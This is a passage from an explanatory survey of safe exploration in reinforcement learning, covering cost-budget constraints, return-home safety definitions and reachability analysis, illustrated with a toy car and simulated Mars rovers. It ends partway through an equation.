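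The first condition in the simplified problem keeps the predicted cost within the budget, and the second keeps the new policy inside a "trust region" around the old one. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly changing the parameters alters the agent's action probabilities, and $\delta$ sets the size of the region. If no policy in the region meets the budget, the agent takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. CPO also uses a multiplier, but it calculates a new one at each update, so the multiplier doesn't lag behind the policy.

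Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far an exact CPO update can overshoot the budget:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy and then going back to the old one. This guarantee is weak when the discount factor is close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, for example, the last term is about $1400\epsilon$. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost is at most 100, so the bound is useless once $\epsilon$ is above about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that stays within the budget at every step, provided that the first policy does. They didn't use it because its steps would be too small.

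In one task in the CPO experiments, simulated robots earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. In another, they collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training, while the Lagrangian method often overshot the limit or overcorrected. A fixed penalty did worse. With a coefficient of 1, the four-legged robot ignored the zone, and with a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

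### How expected cost became the default

Limiting expected cost is appealing partly because expected cost has the same form as expected return. If both use the same discount factor, reward minus $\lambda$ times cost is itself a reward, so almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm can be adapted to handle the constraint with very little extra work.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduces Safety Gym and proposes constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. It argues that safety engineers already work this way, by identifying hazards and keeping the system away from them. Costs kept separate from the reward can also carry over between tasks. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another.

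Ray and colleagues also address the objection that constraints just move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that agents can learn cost functions from human data, as they already do with reward functions. That is a fair reply, but the cost function still has to be specified or learned correctly.

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box in a room full of obstacles. The layout changes in every episode. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a marked hazard or knocking over a vase, and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 steps, without discounting.

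Ray and colleagues' results contradicted the earlier finding about CPO. Averaged over 18 environments, CPO finished training with 59% of the excess cost of an unconstrained agent, compared with 2 to 3% for two Lagrangian methods. But the Lagrangian methods achieved only a quarter to a third of the unconstrained agent's return, while CPO achieved 78%. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's violations to approximation errors in harder environments. They had also left out a component that Achiam and colleagues used, a learned predictor of failure that adds a safety margin to the cost.

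*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor to Safety Gym with more robots and tasks and a library of 16 algorithms. In the paper's results, policies trained with CPO exceeded the cost limit on 12 of 20 navigation tasks. Those trained with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to PPO, exceeded it on 6, but their cost varied more around the limit during training than CPO's.

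Newer benchmarks use the same definition. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) applies it to problems from operations research. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes a bound on expected cumulative cost as the most widely adopted approach in the field, and also uses the limit of 25.

### Seven formulations

Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations, including expected cumulative cost. They group the first four in the table as based on expectations and the last three as having constraints that must hold almost surely (with probability 1). An episode runs from step 0 to step $H$, $c_h$ is the cost at step $h$, $\xi$ is a limit and $\Phi$ is the set of error states.

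| Group | What it limits | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Expected cumulative cost | $E[\sum_h \gamma^h c_h] \le \xi$ |
| Expectation | Expected visits to error states | $E[\sum_h \gamma^h \mathbb{1}(s_h \in \Phi)] \le \xi$ |
| Expectation | Chance of any error in the episode | $P(\text{some } s_h \in \Phi) \le \xi$ |
| Expectation | Expected cost at each step | $E[c_h] \le \xi_h$ for every $h$ |
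| Almost sure | Cumulative cost of every run | $P(\sum_h \gamma^h c_h \le \xi) = 1$ |
| Almost sure | Cost at each step, fixed limit | $P(c_h \le \xi) = 1$ for every $h$ |
| Almost sure | Cost at each step, changing limit | $P(c_h \le \xi_h) = 1$ for every $h$ |

(The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't.)

Geibel and Wysotzki's risk limit bounds the probability of any error. Wachi and colleagues group it with limits on expected values. They note that it is hard to handle directly, so most researchers rely on assumptions or approximations, such as replacing it with a limit on the expected number of visits to error states.

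Some of these formulations are special cases of others. Expected visits are expected cumulative cost with a cost of 1 in each error state. A fixed limit is a changing limit that happens to stay the same. It is less obvious that a limit on a total can become a limit on single steps. To show this, Wachi and colleagues keep track of the remaining budget $\eta$, which starts at $\xi$ and changes after every step:

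$$\eta_0 = \xi, \qquad \eta_{h+1} = \frac{\eta_h - c_h}{\gamma}$$

The total discounted cost of a run is at most $\xi$ exactly when $c_h \le \eta_h$ at every step. Writing out the recursion gives

$$\eta_h = \gamma^{-h}\left(\xi - \sum_{i=0}^{h-1} \gamma^i c_i\right)$$

so $c_h \le \eta_h$ means that the discounted costs up to and including step $h$ add up to at most $\xi$. If this is true at the last step, the whole run is within the budget. Conversely, if the whole run is within the budget, so is every earlier part of it, because costs are never negative and the sum can only grow.

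Dividing by $\gamma$ at each step makes the remaining budget grow. With a budget of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a driver who incurs a cost of 0.5 at the first step has about 0.56 left at the next. If the driver incurs no further cost, this grows to 1.05 by step 7, enough to allow a violation with a cost of 1.

An almost-sure limit on cumulative cost is therefore a special case of an almost-sure limit at each step. Sauté RL, for example, uses this directly by adding the remaining budget to the state, so that the agent can act more carefully as the budget runs out. The same argument works for expected costs if one averages both sides, but it's less useful there. The limit at each step becomes the average remaining budget, which depends on the policy and so can't be fixed in advance. A single run can also exceed the budget as long as other runs stay far enough below it.

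Wachi and colleagues also relate the chance of any error to the expected number of errors:

$$P\left(\text{some } s_h \in \Phi\right) \le \sum_{h} P(s_h \in \Phi) = E\left[\sum_{h} \mathbb{1}(s_h \in \Phi)\right]$$

The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The equality holds because, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's sum of costs, the average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. So if a policy spends an average of at most 0.05 steps per run in error states, at most 5% of its runs contain an error.

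A policy can meet a limit on the risk of any error and still exceed the same limit on the expected number of errors. If one run in a hundred contains ten errors and the others contain none, the chance of any error is 0.01, well below a limit of 0.05, but the expected number of errors is 0.1, which is above it. The two quantities are equal when an error ends the run, as a crash does for the toy car.

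### What a budget permits

If an agent stays exactly at a 5% limit on crashes throughout a training run of 10,000 episodes, it will crash about 500 times before anyone uses the finished policy, even though every policy it followed during training was safe by this definition. That many crashes would be harmless for a simulated robot but unacceptable for a real car.

In Safety Gym, the two simpler robots train for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, so an agent that stays exactly at the limit of 25 per episode takes 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps, as well as the cost of the final policy. They acknowledge that a steady agent and one that swings between very safe and very unsafe policies can have the same cost rate.

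Discounting makes the definition even weaker. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 300 has a discounted cost of $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.049, so a policy that is certain to crash at step 300 stays within a budget of 0.05. The inequality between expected visits and the chance of an error doesn't rule this out, because it only holds for undiscounted counts.

Discounting also changes what a given limit means. With this discount factor, a robot that spends a quarter of its time in an error state, evenly spread, has a discounted cost of about 25, while its undiscounted cost in a 1,000-step episode is 250. Counting costs without a discount, as Ray and colleagues do, is better for safety.

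Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object to expected cost because it averages the danger of one moment over the whole trajectory. A self-driving car, for example, has to keep a safe distance from other vehicles at every moment, not just on average. They add that choosing a limit takes engineering intuition and that the right limit varies from task to task.

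These objections are good when a single failure is catastrophic, but budgets are defensible because noisy dynamics often make it impossible to guarantee safety. If the toy car's brakes can slip, a rule requiring safety with probability 1 prohibits driving, whereas a budget can allow tiny risks while ruling out large ones.

Many harms are tolerable in small amounts. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost doesn't make a system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for scuffed furniture or brief speeding, but less so for injuries.

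Budgets also let people choose how much reward to give up for safety. In the example at $(2,1)$, the best policy earns 0.09 with a budget of 0.01, 0.45 with a budget of 0.05, and 0.9 with a budget of 0.1. Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure constraints usually make an agent safer but reduce its reward.

A designer who worries about rare disasters can instead limit the probability of a high total cost, or the average cost of the worst few percent of runs. Ray and colleagues mention both options. These limits still allow some cost, but they do not let many harmless runs offset a few terrible ones.

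At a budget of zero, the definition becomes as strict as possible. Let $N$ be the number of steps that a run spends in error states. If $E[N] \le 0$, then $N$ must be 0 with probability 1, because $N$ is never negative and any chance of a positive value would make its average positive. An undiscounted budget of zero is therefore the same as avoiding error states with probability 1. (Discounting makes no difference in this one case, because every error still adds something to the total.)

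*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats the requirement that catastrophic failures never happen as this limiting case of a CMDP. It points out that ordinary CMDPs permit rare catastrophic failures in individual runs.

The usual algorithms work poorly in the limiting case $d = 0$. Each update then adds $\alpha J_C(\pi_k)$, which is never negative, to the multiplier, so the multiplier can never decrease. At $(2,1)$ with slippery brakes, every policy has a crash risk of at least 0.01, so no policy meets the budget and the multiplier rises forever.

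### Violations during training

The definition of a CMDP specifies which policies are acceptable, but Ray and colleagues note that it does not by itself provide a way to keep an agent within the limit while it explores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that Lagrangian methods do not guarantee zero violations during learning and that physical systems often need further safeguards.

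Zhang and colleagues report that in recent experiments, both ordinary and PID Lagrangian methods often violated the constraint. Their method estimates disturbances to the Lagrange multiplier and corrects for them. It reduced violation rates by up to 74%, so about a quarter of the violations remained even in the best case.

*SteinGate* (2026) reports that the Lagrangian methods it tested stayed above the cost limit for long periods. CPO's cost stayed near or above the limit and frequently violated it. Algorithms that track the remaining budget, including a PPO version of Sauté RL, exceeded the limit by less but still did so often. In the comparison by Oh and colleagues, CPO caused the most violations on one task and the second most on another.

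A benchmark's main results can leave out safety violations during training. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents with seven safe-learning methods for 500 million steps per run, and called a policy safe if its average cost per episode was below 25 at the end of training. They reported violations during training separately. By the main measure, an agent could exceed the cost limit for most of a run and still count as safe.

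Staying within the budget is also very different from having no violations. *SB-TRPO* (2025) measures the share of episodes without any violations. When the task was to reach a series of goals, PPO-Lagrangian had none in 47% of episodes with a simple robot and 45% with a robot car. CPO had none in 86% and 82%, but its average reward was negative in both cases, so it was hardly doing the task.

Researchers are trying to make policy updates enforce the limit more strictly. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) changes how CPO-style algorithms measure the distance between policies, so that the trust region contains only safe ones. In theory, this keeps the agent within the limit throughout training. According to *CSPO* (2026), this algorithm still has a recovery step for when the current policy is unsafe, which can happen if the initial policy was unsafe or an estimate was wrong.

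Even with better updates, a model-free agent must incur costs to learn about them. Similarly, in the ordinary Lagrangian method, the multiplier that penalizes cost starts at zero and rises only after the agent has exceeded the cost limit.

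## Safety as the ability to return

A budget counts all harm in the same units, whether or not the agent can undo it. Another family of definitions is based on reversibility and treats exploration as safe as long as the agent can still return. A skier applies the same reasoning by avoiding a valley that has no lift, even if the valley is pleasant.

"Recoverable" can mean several things. A robot that falls over and stands up again has recovered from an error state. A car that brakes at $(4,3)$ and stops one metre from the wall has avoided an error state in time, which is also the purpose of the backup policies of Hans and colleagues. A rover that drives back to its lander has returned home, whether or not it was ever in danger. Moldovan and Abbeel base their definition on this last meaning.

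### Ergodicity

An MDP is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel say informally that in an ergodic environment "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". A helicopter's environment is not ergodic, because the helicopter can't take off again after a crash. The environment of a software agent that can delete files without a backup isn't ergodic either, nor is the toy car's, since $d$ never increases.

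Most guarantees for exploration algorithms assume ergodicity. R-max, for instance, works only if the agent can always reach the transitions it doesn't yet know well, and an agent at the bottom of a pit can't, however large the exploration bonus. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. Without ergodicity, R-max loses its efficiency guarantee, so it can explore poorly as well as dangerously.

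Requiring that the agent can always return would be too strict, because almost any system has a tiny chance of being broken by an unlucky sequence of events. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require that the agent can return with at least a chosen probability.

### Delta-safe policies

Their definition has six ingredients:

- The belief $\beta$ is a probability distribution over the possible dynamics.
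- The home state $s_0$ is where the agent starts.
- The outbound policy $\pi_o$ explores.
- The recall time $T$ is the moment when someone ends the exploration, perhaps because fuel is running low. A recall comes with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ it takes about 100 steps on average.
- The return policy $\pi_r$ takes over at the recall and tries to reach $s_0$.
- The safety level $\delta$ is the required probability of getting home.

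An outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy for which

$$E_{P \sim \beta}\left[\sum_{s} \Pr(S_T = s \mid P, \pi_o)\ \Pr(\text{home from } s \mid P, \pi_r)\right] \ge \delta$$

Here $P$ is the true dynamics and $S_T$ is the agent's state when it is recalled. The last factor is the chance of getting home from state $s$. The sum averages this chance over the states the agent might be in at that time, and the expectation $E$ averages the result over the dynamics the agent considers possible.

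The main advantage of this definition is that nobody has to list the error states. A wrecked helicopter can't fly home, so a crash counts as unsafe even if nobody has labelled it an error. The definition is also fairly permissive. In an earlier workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel explain that actions have to be reversible eventually, not immediately. A rover may drive down a slope that it can't climb if it knows another way back.

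### Planning under the definition

Checking whether a policy is $\delta$-safe can be very hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this with 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold, and the problem is to decide whether all the clauses can hold at once. In the proof, an agent walks from its home $D$ to a state $S$ and stays there. The way back leads through every clause in turn. The agent can pass a clause only through a condition that is true, but it doesn't know which conditions are true. So it has some chance of getting home exactly when the formula has a solution.

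The problem is therefore NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Strictly, the proof shows that it is hard to check whether a given policy is safe, since an agent can trivially be safe by never leaving $D$. The difficulty comes from the agent's uncertain belief about the dynamics, because linear programming solves the problem efficiently when the dynamics are known.

Moldovan and Abbeel get round this by replacing the belief with a single MDP that has the average transition probabilities, and then subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

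$$\sigma_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} E_{\beta}\left[\min\left(0,\ P_{s,a,s'} - E_{\beta}[P_{s,a,s'}]\right)\right]$$

The exact correction would weight each deviation from the average by the chance of getting home from $s'$. The agent doesn't know that chance, but it is between 0 and 1, so the formula can use the worst case. It treats every transition that is less likely than average as certain to lead home, and every one that is more likely than average as never leading home. The result is always a lower bound on the true chance of getting home.

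Suppose a rover's way home leads over one square of unknown height. Five heights are equally likely, and one of them blocks the path, so the true chance of getting home is 0.8. In the average MDP, each attempt to cross succeeds with probability 0.8 and the rover can keep trying, so it gets home with certainty. That result is badly wrong, because if the square is too high, every attempt fails. The penalty is $-2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = -0.32$ per attempt, and crossing in the average MDP takes 1.25 attempts on average, so the total penalty is $-0.4$ and the lower bound on the chance of getting home is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's test grids with a square like this, the explorer took the risk at safety levels up to 0.6, and they note that their method overestimates the chance of failure by a factor of two.

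The algorithm has two steps:

1. It finds the best return policy in the average MDP, with a reward of 1 for reaching home and the penalty $\sigma$ for every uncertain move. The value $v_s$ of this policy is a lower bound on the chance of getting home from $s$.
2. It finds the outbound policy with the highest reward plus exploration bonus, subject to

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left((1-\gamma)\, v_{S_t} + \gamma\, \sigma_{S_t,A_t}\right)\right] \ge \delta$$

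The factor $\gamma^t(1-\gamma)$ is the probability that the recall comes at time step $t$. The second step is a constrained MDP in which the constraint is on the probability of returning home instead of on a cost.

After every action, the agent updates its belief and plans again, with its current state as the new home state. The guarantee therefore covers returning to the agent's current state, not to its original starting point. At a safety level of 0.98, the chance of returning to the original start could fall to about 13% after 100 plans if every plan used its full 2% risk allowance in the first step and the risks were independent.

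### Exploring grids and Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the algorithm on grids whose squares had random heights from 1 to 5. The agent could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of the squares around it. A version of R-max that earned a bonus for uncovering unknown squares got stuck before it had seen the whole map, but saw all of it when the safety constraint was added. In another grid, the safe explorer rejected a move because it had found no way back, then changed its assessment after seeing more of the map. On randomly generated grids, adding the constraint increased the share of squares explored.

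The Mars experiment used real elevation data for an area of two square kilometres, divided into squares of 20 by 20 metres. The simulated rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees. Signals from Earth take too long for an operator to steer a rover out of trouble, so it had to plan its own route. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain (measured as entropy) in 15,000 steps and how long it took to plan each step.

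| Safety level | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The rover without a constraint soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the other three learned more than twice as much. But with the constraint at 0.98, the rover learned only about a fifth of what it learned at 0.70, and at 1.0 it couldn't explore safely at all. A rover with a 0.98 constraint based on average dynamics, without the penalty, did as badly as the rover with no constraint.

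### Three simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel defend their definition with counterexamples to three simpler ones.

An agent's chance of being able to return home depends on its whole policy, so it can't be judged from a list of safe states and actions. In Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample, action $a$ takes the agent from its home $S$ to a state $B$ with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a sink $E$, which it can never leave. From $B$ the agent can move about harmlessly, go home, or take action $c$, which sends it to $E$ with probability 0.1. A policy that takes $a$ once and then only harmless actions keeps a way home with probability 0.8. A policy that takes $a$ and then repeats $c$ forever ends in $E$ with probability 1, although it also takes $a$ in $S$ and visits $B$. Banning $c$ doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that keeps going home and setting out again takes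 a new 20% risk on each trip. After two trips, its chance of still having a way home is 0.64.

Moldovan and Abbeel require a single return policy for the whole belief, because it isn't enough for each possible world to have its own. Suppose the agent can go from $S$ to $B$, and the way back leads through $U$ in one world and through $L$ in the other, with both worlds equally likely. Each world has a return policy, but the agent doesn't know which world it is in, and a wrong guess leaves it stranded.

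Using average dynamics fails for the same reason as in the examples of the driver with doubtful brakes and the rover with the unknown square. In the counterexample, a policy that repeats one action is safe in the average MDP but unsafe under the belief.

The counterexample to lists of states fails if the agent tolerates no risk and knows the dynamics. Such an agent can work out all the states from which some policy gets home with certainty, and call an action safe if every possible outcome is one of these states. A policy that takes only safe actions always has a way home. Taking any other action may lead outside the set, and the recall may come at that moment, so a policy that does this isn't safe at level 1. Action $a$ in $S$ is therefore unsafe because of its 20% risk, and the conflict between the two policies disappears.

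It also disappears if the state includes the remaining risk allowance, much as Sauté RL adds the remaining budget. With an allowance of 0.2, the agent starts in $(S, 0.2)$. Action $a$ uses up the allowance and takes the agent to $(B, 0)$. When the agent goes home, it is in $(S, 0)$, where it may not take $a$ again. With unknown dynamics, the state would also need to include what the agent has learned, since this affects which way home it should try.

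So a set of ordinary states can rule out risk but can't express a tolerance for some of it. In their workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel themselves suggest using a set of safe states for systems that an expert understands well. Experienced helicopter pilots, for example, can specify the speeds and angles from which a helicopter would still land safely if its controls shut down.

### SafeMDP

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, do use sets. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are dangerous. Every state has an unknown safety value $r(s)$, which must not fall below a threshold $h$. The agent may visit a new state only if it meets three conditions:

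- The state is above the threshold.
- The agent can reach it from the states it already knows to be safe.
- The agent can return from it to those states without going below the threshold on the way.

The agent can't learn anything safely unless nearby states have similar safety values, so Turchetta and colleagues assume that $r$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. They also model $r$ as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for each unvisited state along with a margin of error. If $l_t(s')$ is the lower end of the margin for a known state $s'$, then every state $s$ with

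$$l_t(s') - L\, d(s,s') \ge h$$

is above the threshold, where $d(s,s')$ is the distance between the two. With a threshold of 0, $L = 1$ per metre and a lower end of 2.5, this clears everything within 2.5 metres.

SafeMDP starts from a small set of states that somebody knows to be safe, and repeats the following steps:

1. It uses the inequality to find all the states that are above the threshold.
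2. It keeps those that the agent can reach in one step from the current safe set and from which it can get back.
3. Among the safe states, it looks for those where a good measurement would clear further states, and picks the one with the widest margin of error.
4. The agent travels there by the shortest safe path, measures the safety value and updates the model.

A square at the foot of a ledge may pass the first step but fail the second, because the agent could drop down to it but not climb back. If later measurements show a safe path back around the ledge, the square joins the safe set.

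Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never goes below the threshold and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The guarantee covers the whole run but requires very wide margins of error. In their experiment, they used narrower margins that aim for safety at each iteration separately, as Moldovan and Abbeel had done. They also had to tune the model to the terrain.

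The experiment again used simulated Martian terrain, this time a 120 by 70 metre area with a hill that the rover couldn't climb and a crater that it couldn't leave. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without attempting an unsafe move. A version without the return condition soon reached a state from which it had no safe move. A version without the threshold relied on the movement model, in which Mars is flat and the rover can return from anywhere, so it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

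SafeMDP tries to map the whole safe region, even if the task needs only a small part of it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces an algorithm called GoOSE that explores more selectively. A separate program proposes states that would be useful for the task, and GoOSE explores only to find out whether those states are safe. It also expands the safe set as far as the data allow in a single iteration. If each state in a chain guarantees the safety of the next, SafeMDP needs one iteration per link, whereas GoOSE needs one in total.

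### Unknown and random dynamics

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, by Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, drops the strong assumption that the agent knows exactly where each action leads, and uses no safety threshold. It defines a state as safe if the agent can be certain of getting from it to a set of states that it already knows to be safe. A quadrotor drone, for example, might have to be able to return to hovering.

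The agent assumes that similar actions in similar states have similar results. If it has seen an action's result in one state, the result of the same action in a nearby state must lie within a certain distance of it. Each observation therefore limits the result to a region, and the true result must lie where all these regions overlap. If the whole overlap is inside the safe set, the agent can take the action without knowing exactly where it will end up. The guarantee is absolute rather than probabilistic, but it holds only for deterministic systems, and only if the assumed limit on how quickly the dynamics change from state to state is not too low.

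*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends SafeMDP and GoOSE to random movements with known probabilities. A state counts as returnable only if the agent can head for home from it without any possible outcome taking it out of the returnable set. If every attempt also has some chance of making progress, the agent eventually gets back. In 80 simulated trials, a robot that moved in the intended direction only 35% of the time reached its goal every time without violating the safety threshold. A version of GoOSE that ignored the randomness succeeded in 35% of trials and violated the threshold in the other 65%.

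With continuous states, keeping track of the sets takes too much computation, so Shinde and colleagues drop the return condition. The robot still has to stay below a danger threshold, but it may get stuck. In their main test of this version, the robot reached the goal in 70% of runs, compared with 42% for the baseline, and exceeded the threshold in 7%, compared with 50%.

### Learning to reset and undo

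An agent can also learn a return policy by practising it. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) did this early on with neural networks in *Leave no Trace*, mainly because laboratory robots spend a lot of time waiting for someone to reset their surroundings. Their agent learns a forward policy for the task and a reset policy that restores the starting position, and alternates between them.

Before the agent takes an action from the forward policy, it estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failure earns 0, this is an estimate of the probability of getting back, which plays the same role as $v_s$ in Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm. When the estimate is too low, the agent skips the action and starts the reset. If it fails to reset several times in a row, it requests a "hard reset", in which a person or the simulator puts it back.

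In a small grid, raising the threshold for the estimate from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of hard resets by 78%. A simulated arm that pushed a puck earned the same reward as an ordinary agent but needed half as many hard resets. A simulated running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many, and its final reward was higher because it didn't waste time at the bottom of the cliff. The method reduces irreversible mistakes, but some hard resets remained in these tasks because a reset policy that is still learning can miss a dangerous state.

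In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) let the agent take back a move. The agent estimates how often it returns to a state within a few steps of taking an action there, and penalizes actions that seem hard to reverse. If the result looks much worse than expected, a rollback returns the agent to its previous state. In CliffWalking, a grid of 48 squares beside a cliff, the number of falls per episode dropped from 2.2 to 0.004. In Taxi, a small pick-up and delivery game, the number of illegal pick-ups and drop-offs per episode dropped from 110 to 0.07.

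The rollback was responsible for all of this. With the penalty alone, the agent did slightly worse than ordinary Q-learning in both games, and with the rollback alone it did slightly better than with everything combined. In Taxi it also rolled back about 112 moves per episode, almost exactly the number of illegal moves the ordinary agent made. Apparently the agent kept making these mistakes and the rollback cancelled them. The result shows how useful it is to undo moves where that is possible, as in a simulator. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may not allow this, and that their findings may not carry over from small games to larger problems.

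### Getting home and avoiding harm

In CliffWalking, falling off the cliff gives the agent a reward of −100 and returns it to the start. The fall therefore counts as safe if safety means only being able to return to the start.

The toy car has the opposite problem. It starts at $(10,0)$ with no reverse gear, so it can't return home once it has moved. The only policy that is safe at level 1 is to stay parked, even though the car could easily stop before the wall. Lower safety levels leave a loophole. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a car that waits 400 steps before setting off is 98% safe, because the recall has probably come by then. The car's safety level is the same whether it then stops in time or hits the wall, since it can't return home in either case.

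A larger home set solves this. If home includes every state where the car is stopped in front of the wall, the car can get home from $(4,3)$ but not from $(3,3)$, which is doomed. With this home set, the car can return home exactly when it can avoid a crash, but other agents can stay safe forever without returning anywhere.

Now suppose the car has a reverse gear, and a pothole at $d = 6$ bends the car's axle without stopping the car. A car that hits the pothole and then reverses home is back at $(10,0)$, so its trip was safe at level 1. The damage doesn't count because the state records only distance and speed. A designer could add the condition of the axle to the state, and then the damaged car could no longer return to its original state. But if the state also included the mileage, no trip would be reversible. The designer has to decide which changes matter, which is much the same work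 as labelling error states.

Moldovan and Abbeel address this by letting designers combine the return condition with others, such as a limit on the chance of leaving a predefined set of safe states and actions. SafeMDP's threshold has a similar effect and would keep the car out of the pothole, but SafeMDP would still not let a car without a reverse gear leave home.

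## Safety as keeping failure unreachable

The toy car can't return home once it has moved, but a careful driver can keep it from ever hitting the wall. Control theorists study this kind of safety with reachability analysis. They drop the requirement to return home and look for the states from which the agent can always avoid the error states, even if everything outside its control goes as badly as possible.

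### Forward and backward reachable sets

The forward reachable set of a state contains every state the agent could get to from there. Within two steps of $(10,0)$, the toy car can get to $(9,1)$, $(9,0)$, $(8,1)$ or $(7,2)$, or stay where it is. With more time, the set also includes the wall, because the driver could keep accelerating. That doesn't make $(10,0)$ dangerous, because the driver can choose not to accelerate. Forward sets are more useful for checking a fixed policy, which is safe if no disturbance can take the agent from its starting state to an error state.

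The backward reachable set contains all states from which the agent can't be sure of preventing entry into the error states, given the worst disturbance considered. Apart from the error states themselves, these are the doomed states. (Many papers call the set a backward reachable tube when entry can happen at any moment up to a time limit.)

*A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) defines the backward reachable set by a game between two players. One controls the agent and tries to stay out of the error states, while the other controls the disturbance and tries to force the agent into them. The second player can react to the agent's current action but doesn't know its future actions. The backward reachable set consists of the states from which the second player can force the agent into an error state. An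 agent that can avoid the error states against this opponent can also avoid them under any disturbance within the same limits, such as wind or slippery brakes.

The answer depends heavily on those limits. If the toy car's brakes may slip every time, every moving state is in the backward reachable set. If they can slip at most once per trip, the worst time for a slip is when the driver first brakes, and the car then travels $v(v+1)/2$ metres before it stops. At speed 3, it can stop from seven metres away but not from six. With perfect brakes, it can stop from four. In their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) acknowledge that preparing for the worst disturbance can make an agent too cautious.

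### Working back from the wall

For the car with perfect brakes, we can find the doomed states by hand. We first mark the error states, then mark every state in which all the driver's actions lead to a marked state, and repeat the second step until no new states are marked.

1. The first round marks $(1,2)$, $(1,3)$ and $(2,3)$. Even if the driver brakes, the car moves one more metre from $(1,2)$ and two more from the others, which takes it into the wall.
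2. The second round marks $(3,3)$. Braking leads to $(1,2)$, which is already marked, and not braking leads straight into the wall.
3. The third round adds nothing. The nearest candidate is $(4,3)$, but braking there leads to $(2,2)$, from which the car can stop.

The third round changes nothing, so no later round can either, and these four states are the only doomed ones. From any other allowed state, the driver has an action that avoids all four, so the remaining allowed states also form an invariant set.

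### The safety value function

The marking procedure only sorts states into two groups. To measure how safe a state is, control theorists use a safety margin $g(s)$ that is positive in allowed states and negative in error states. For the car, $g = d - 0.5$ works, because it is 0.5 one metre from the wall and $-0.5$ at the wall. Without disturbances, the safety value function is the smallest margin along the future trajectory when the agent acts as safely as possible:

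$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ g(s_t)$$

The safest thing the driver can do is brake. From speed $v$, the car then travels $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = v(v-1)/2$ metres before it stops, so

$$V(d,v) = d - 0.5 - \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

This is 9.5 at $(10,0)$, 0.5 at $(4,3)$ and $-0.5$ at $(3,3)$. Among the allowed states, it is negative in exactly the four that are doomed. (For simplicity, the formula lets the car carry on through the wall, so $(1,3)$ gets $-2.5$.)

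The worst moment is either now or later, which gives a recursive formula. With a disturbance $w$, it is

$$V(s) = \min\left\{ g(s),\ \max_a \min_w V(s') \right\}$$

Hans and colleagues' formula for the lowest reward to come has the same structure, with rewards in place of margins.

In continuous time, the recursion becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a type of partial differential equation. If the state $x$ changes at the rate $f(x,u,w)$ under control $u$ and disturbance $w$, and the game ends at time $T$, the equation is

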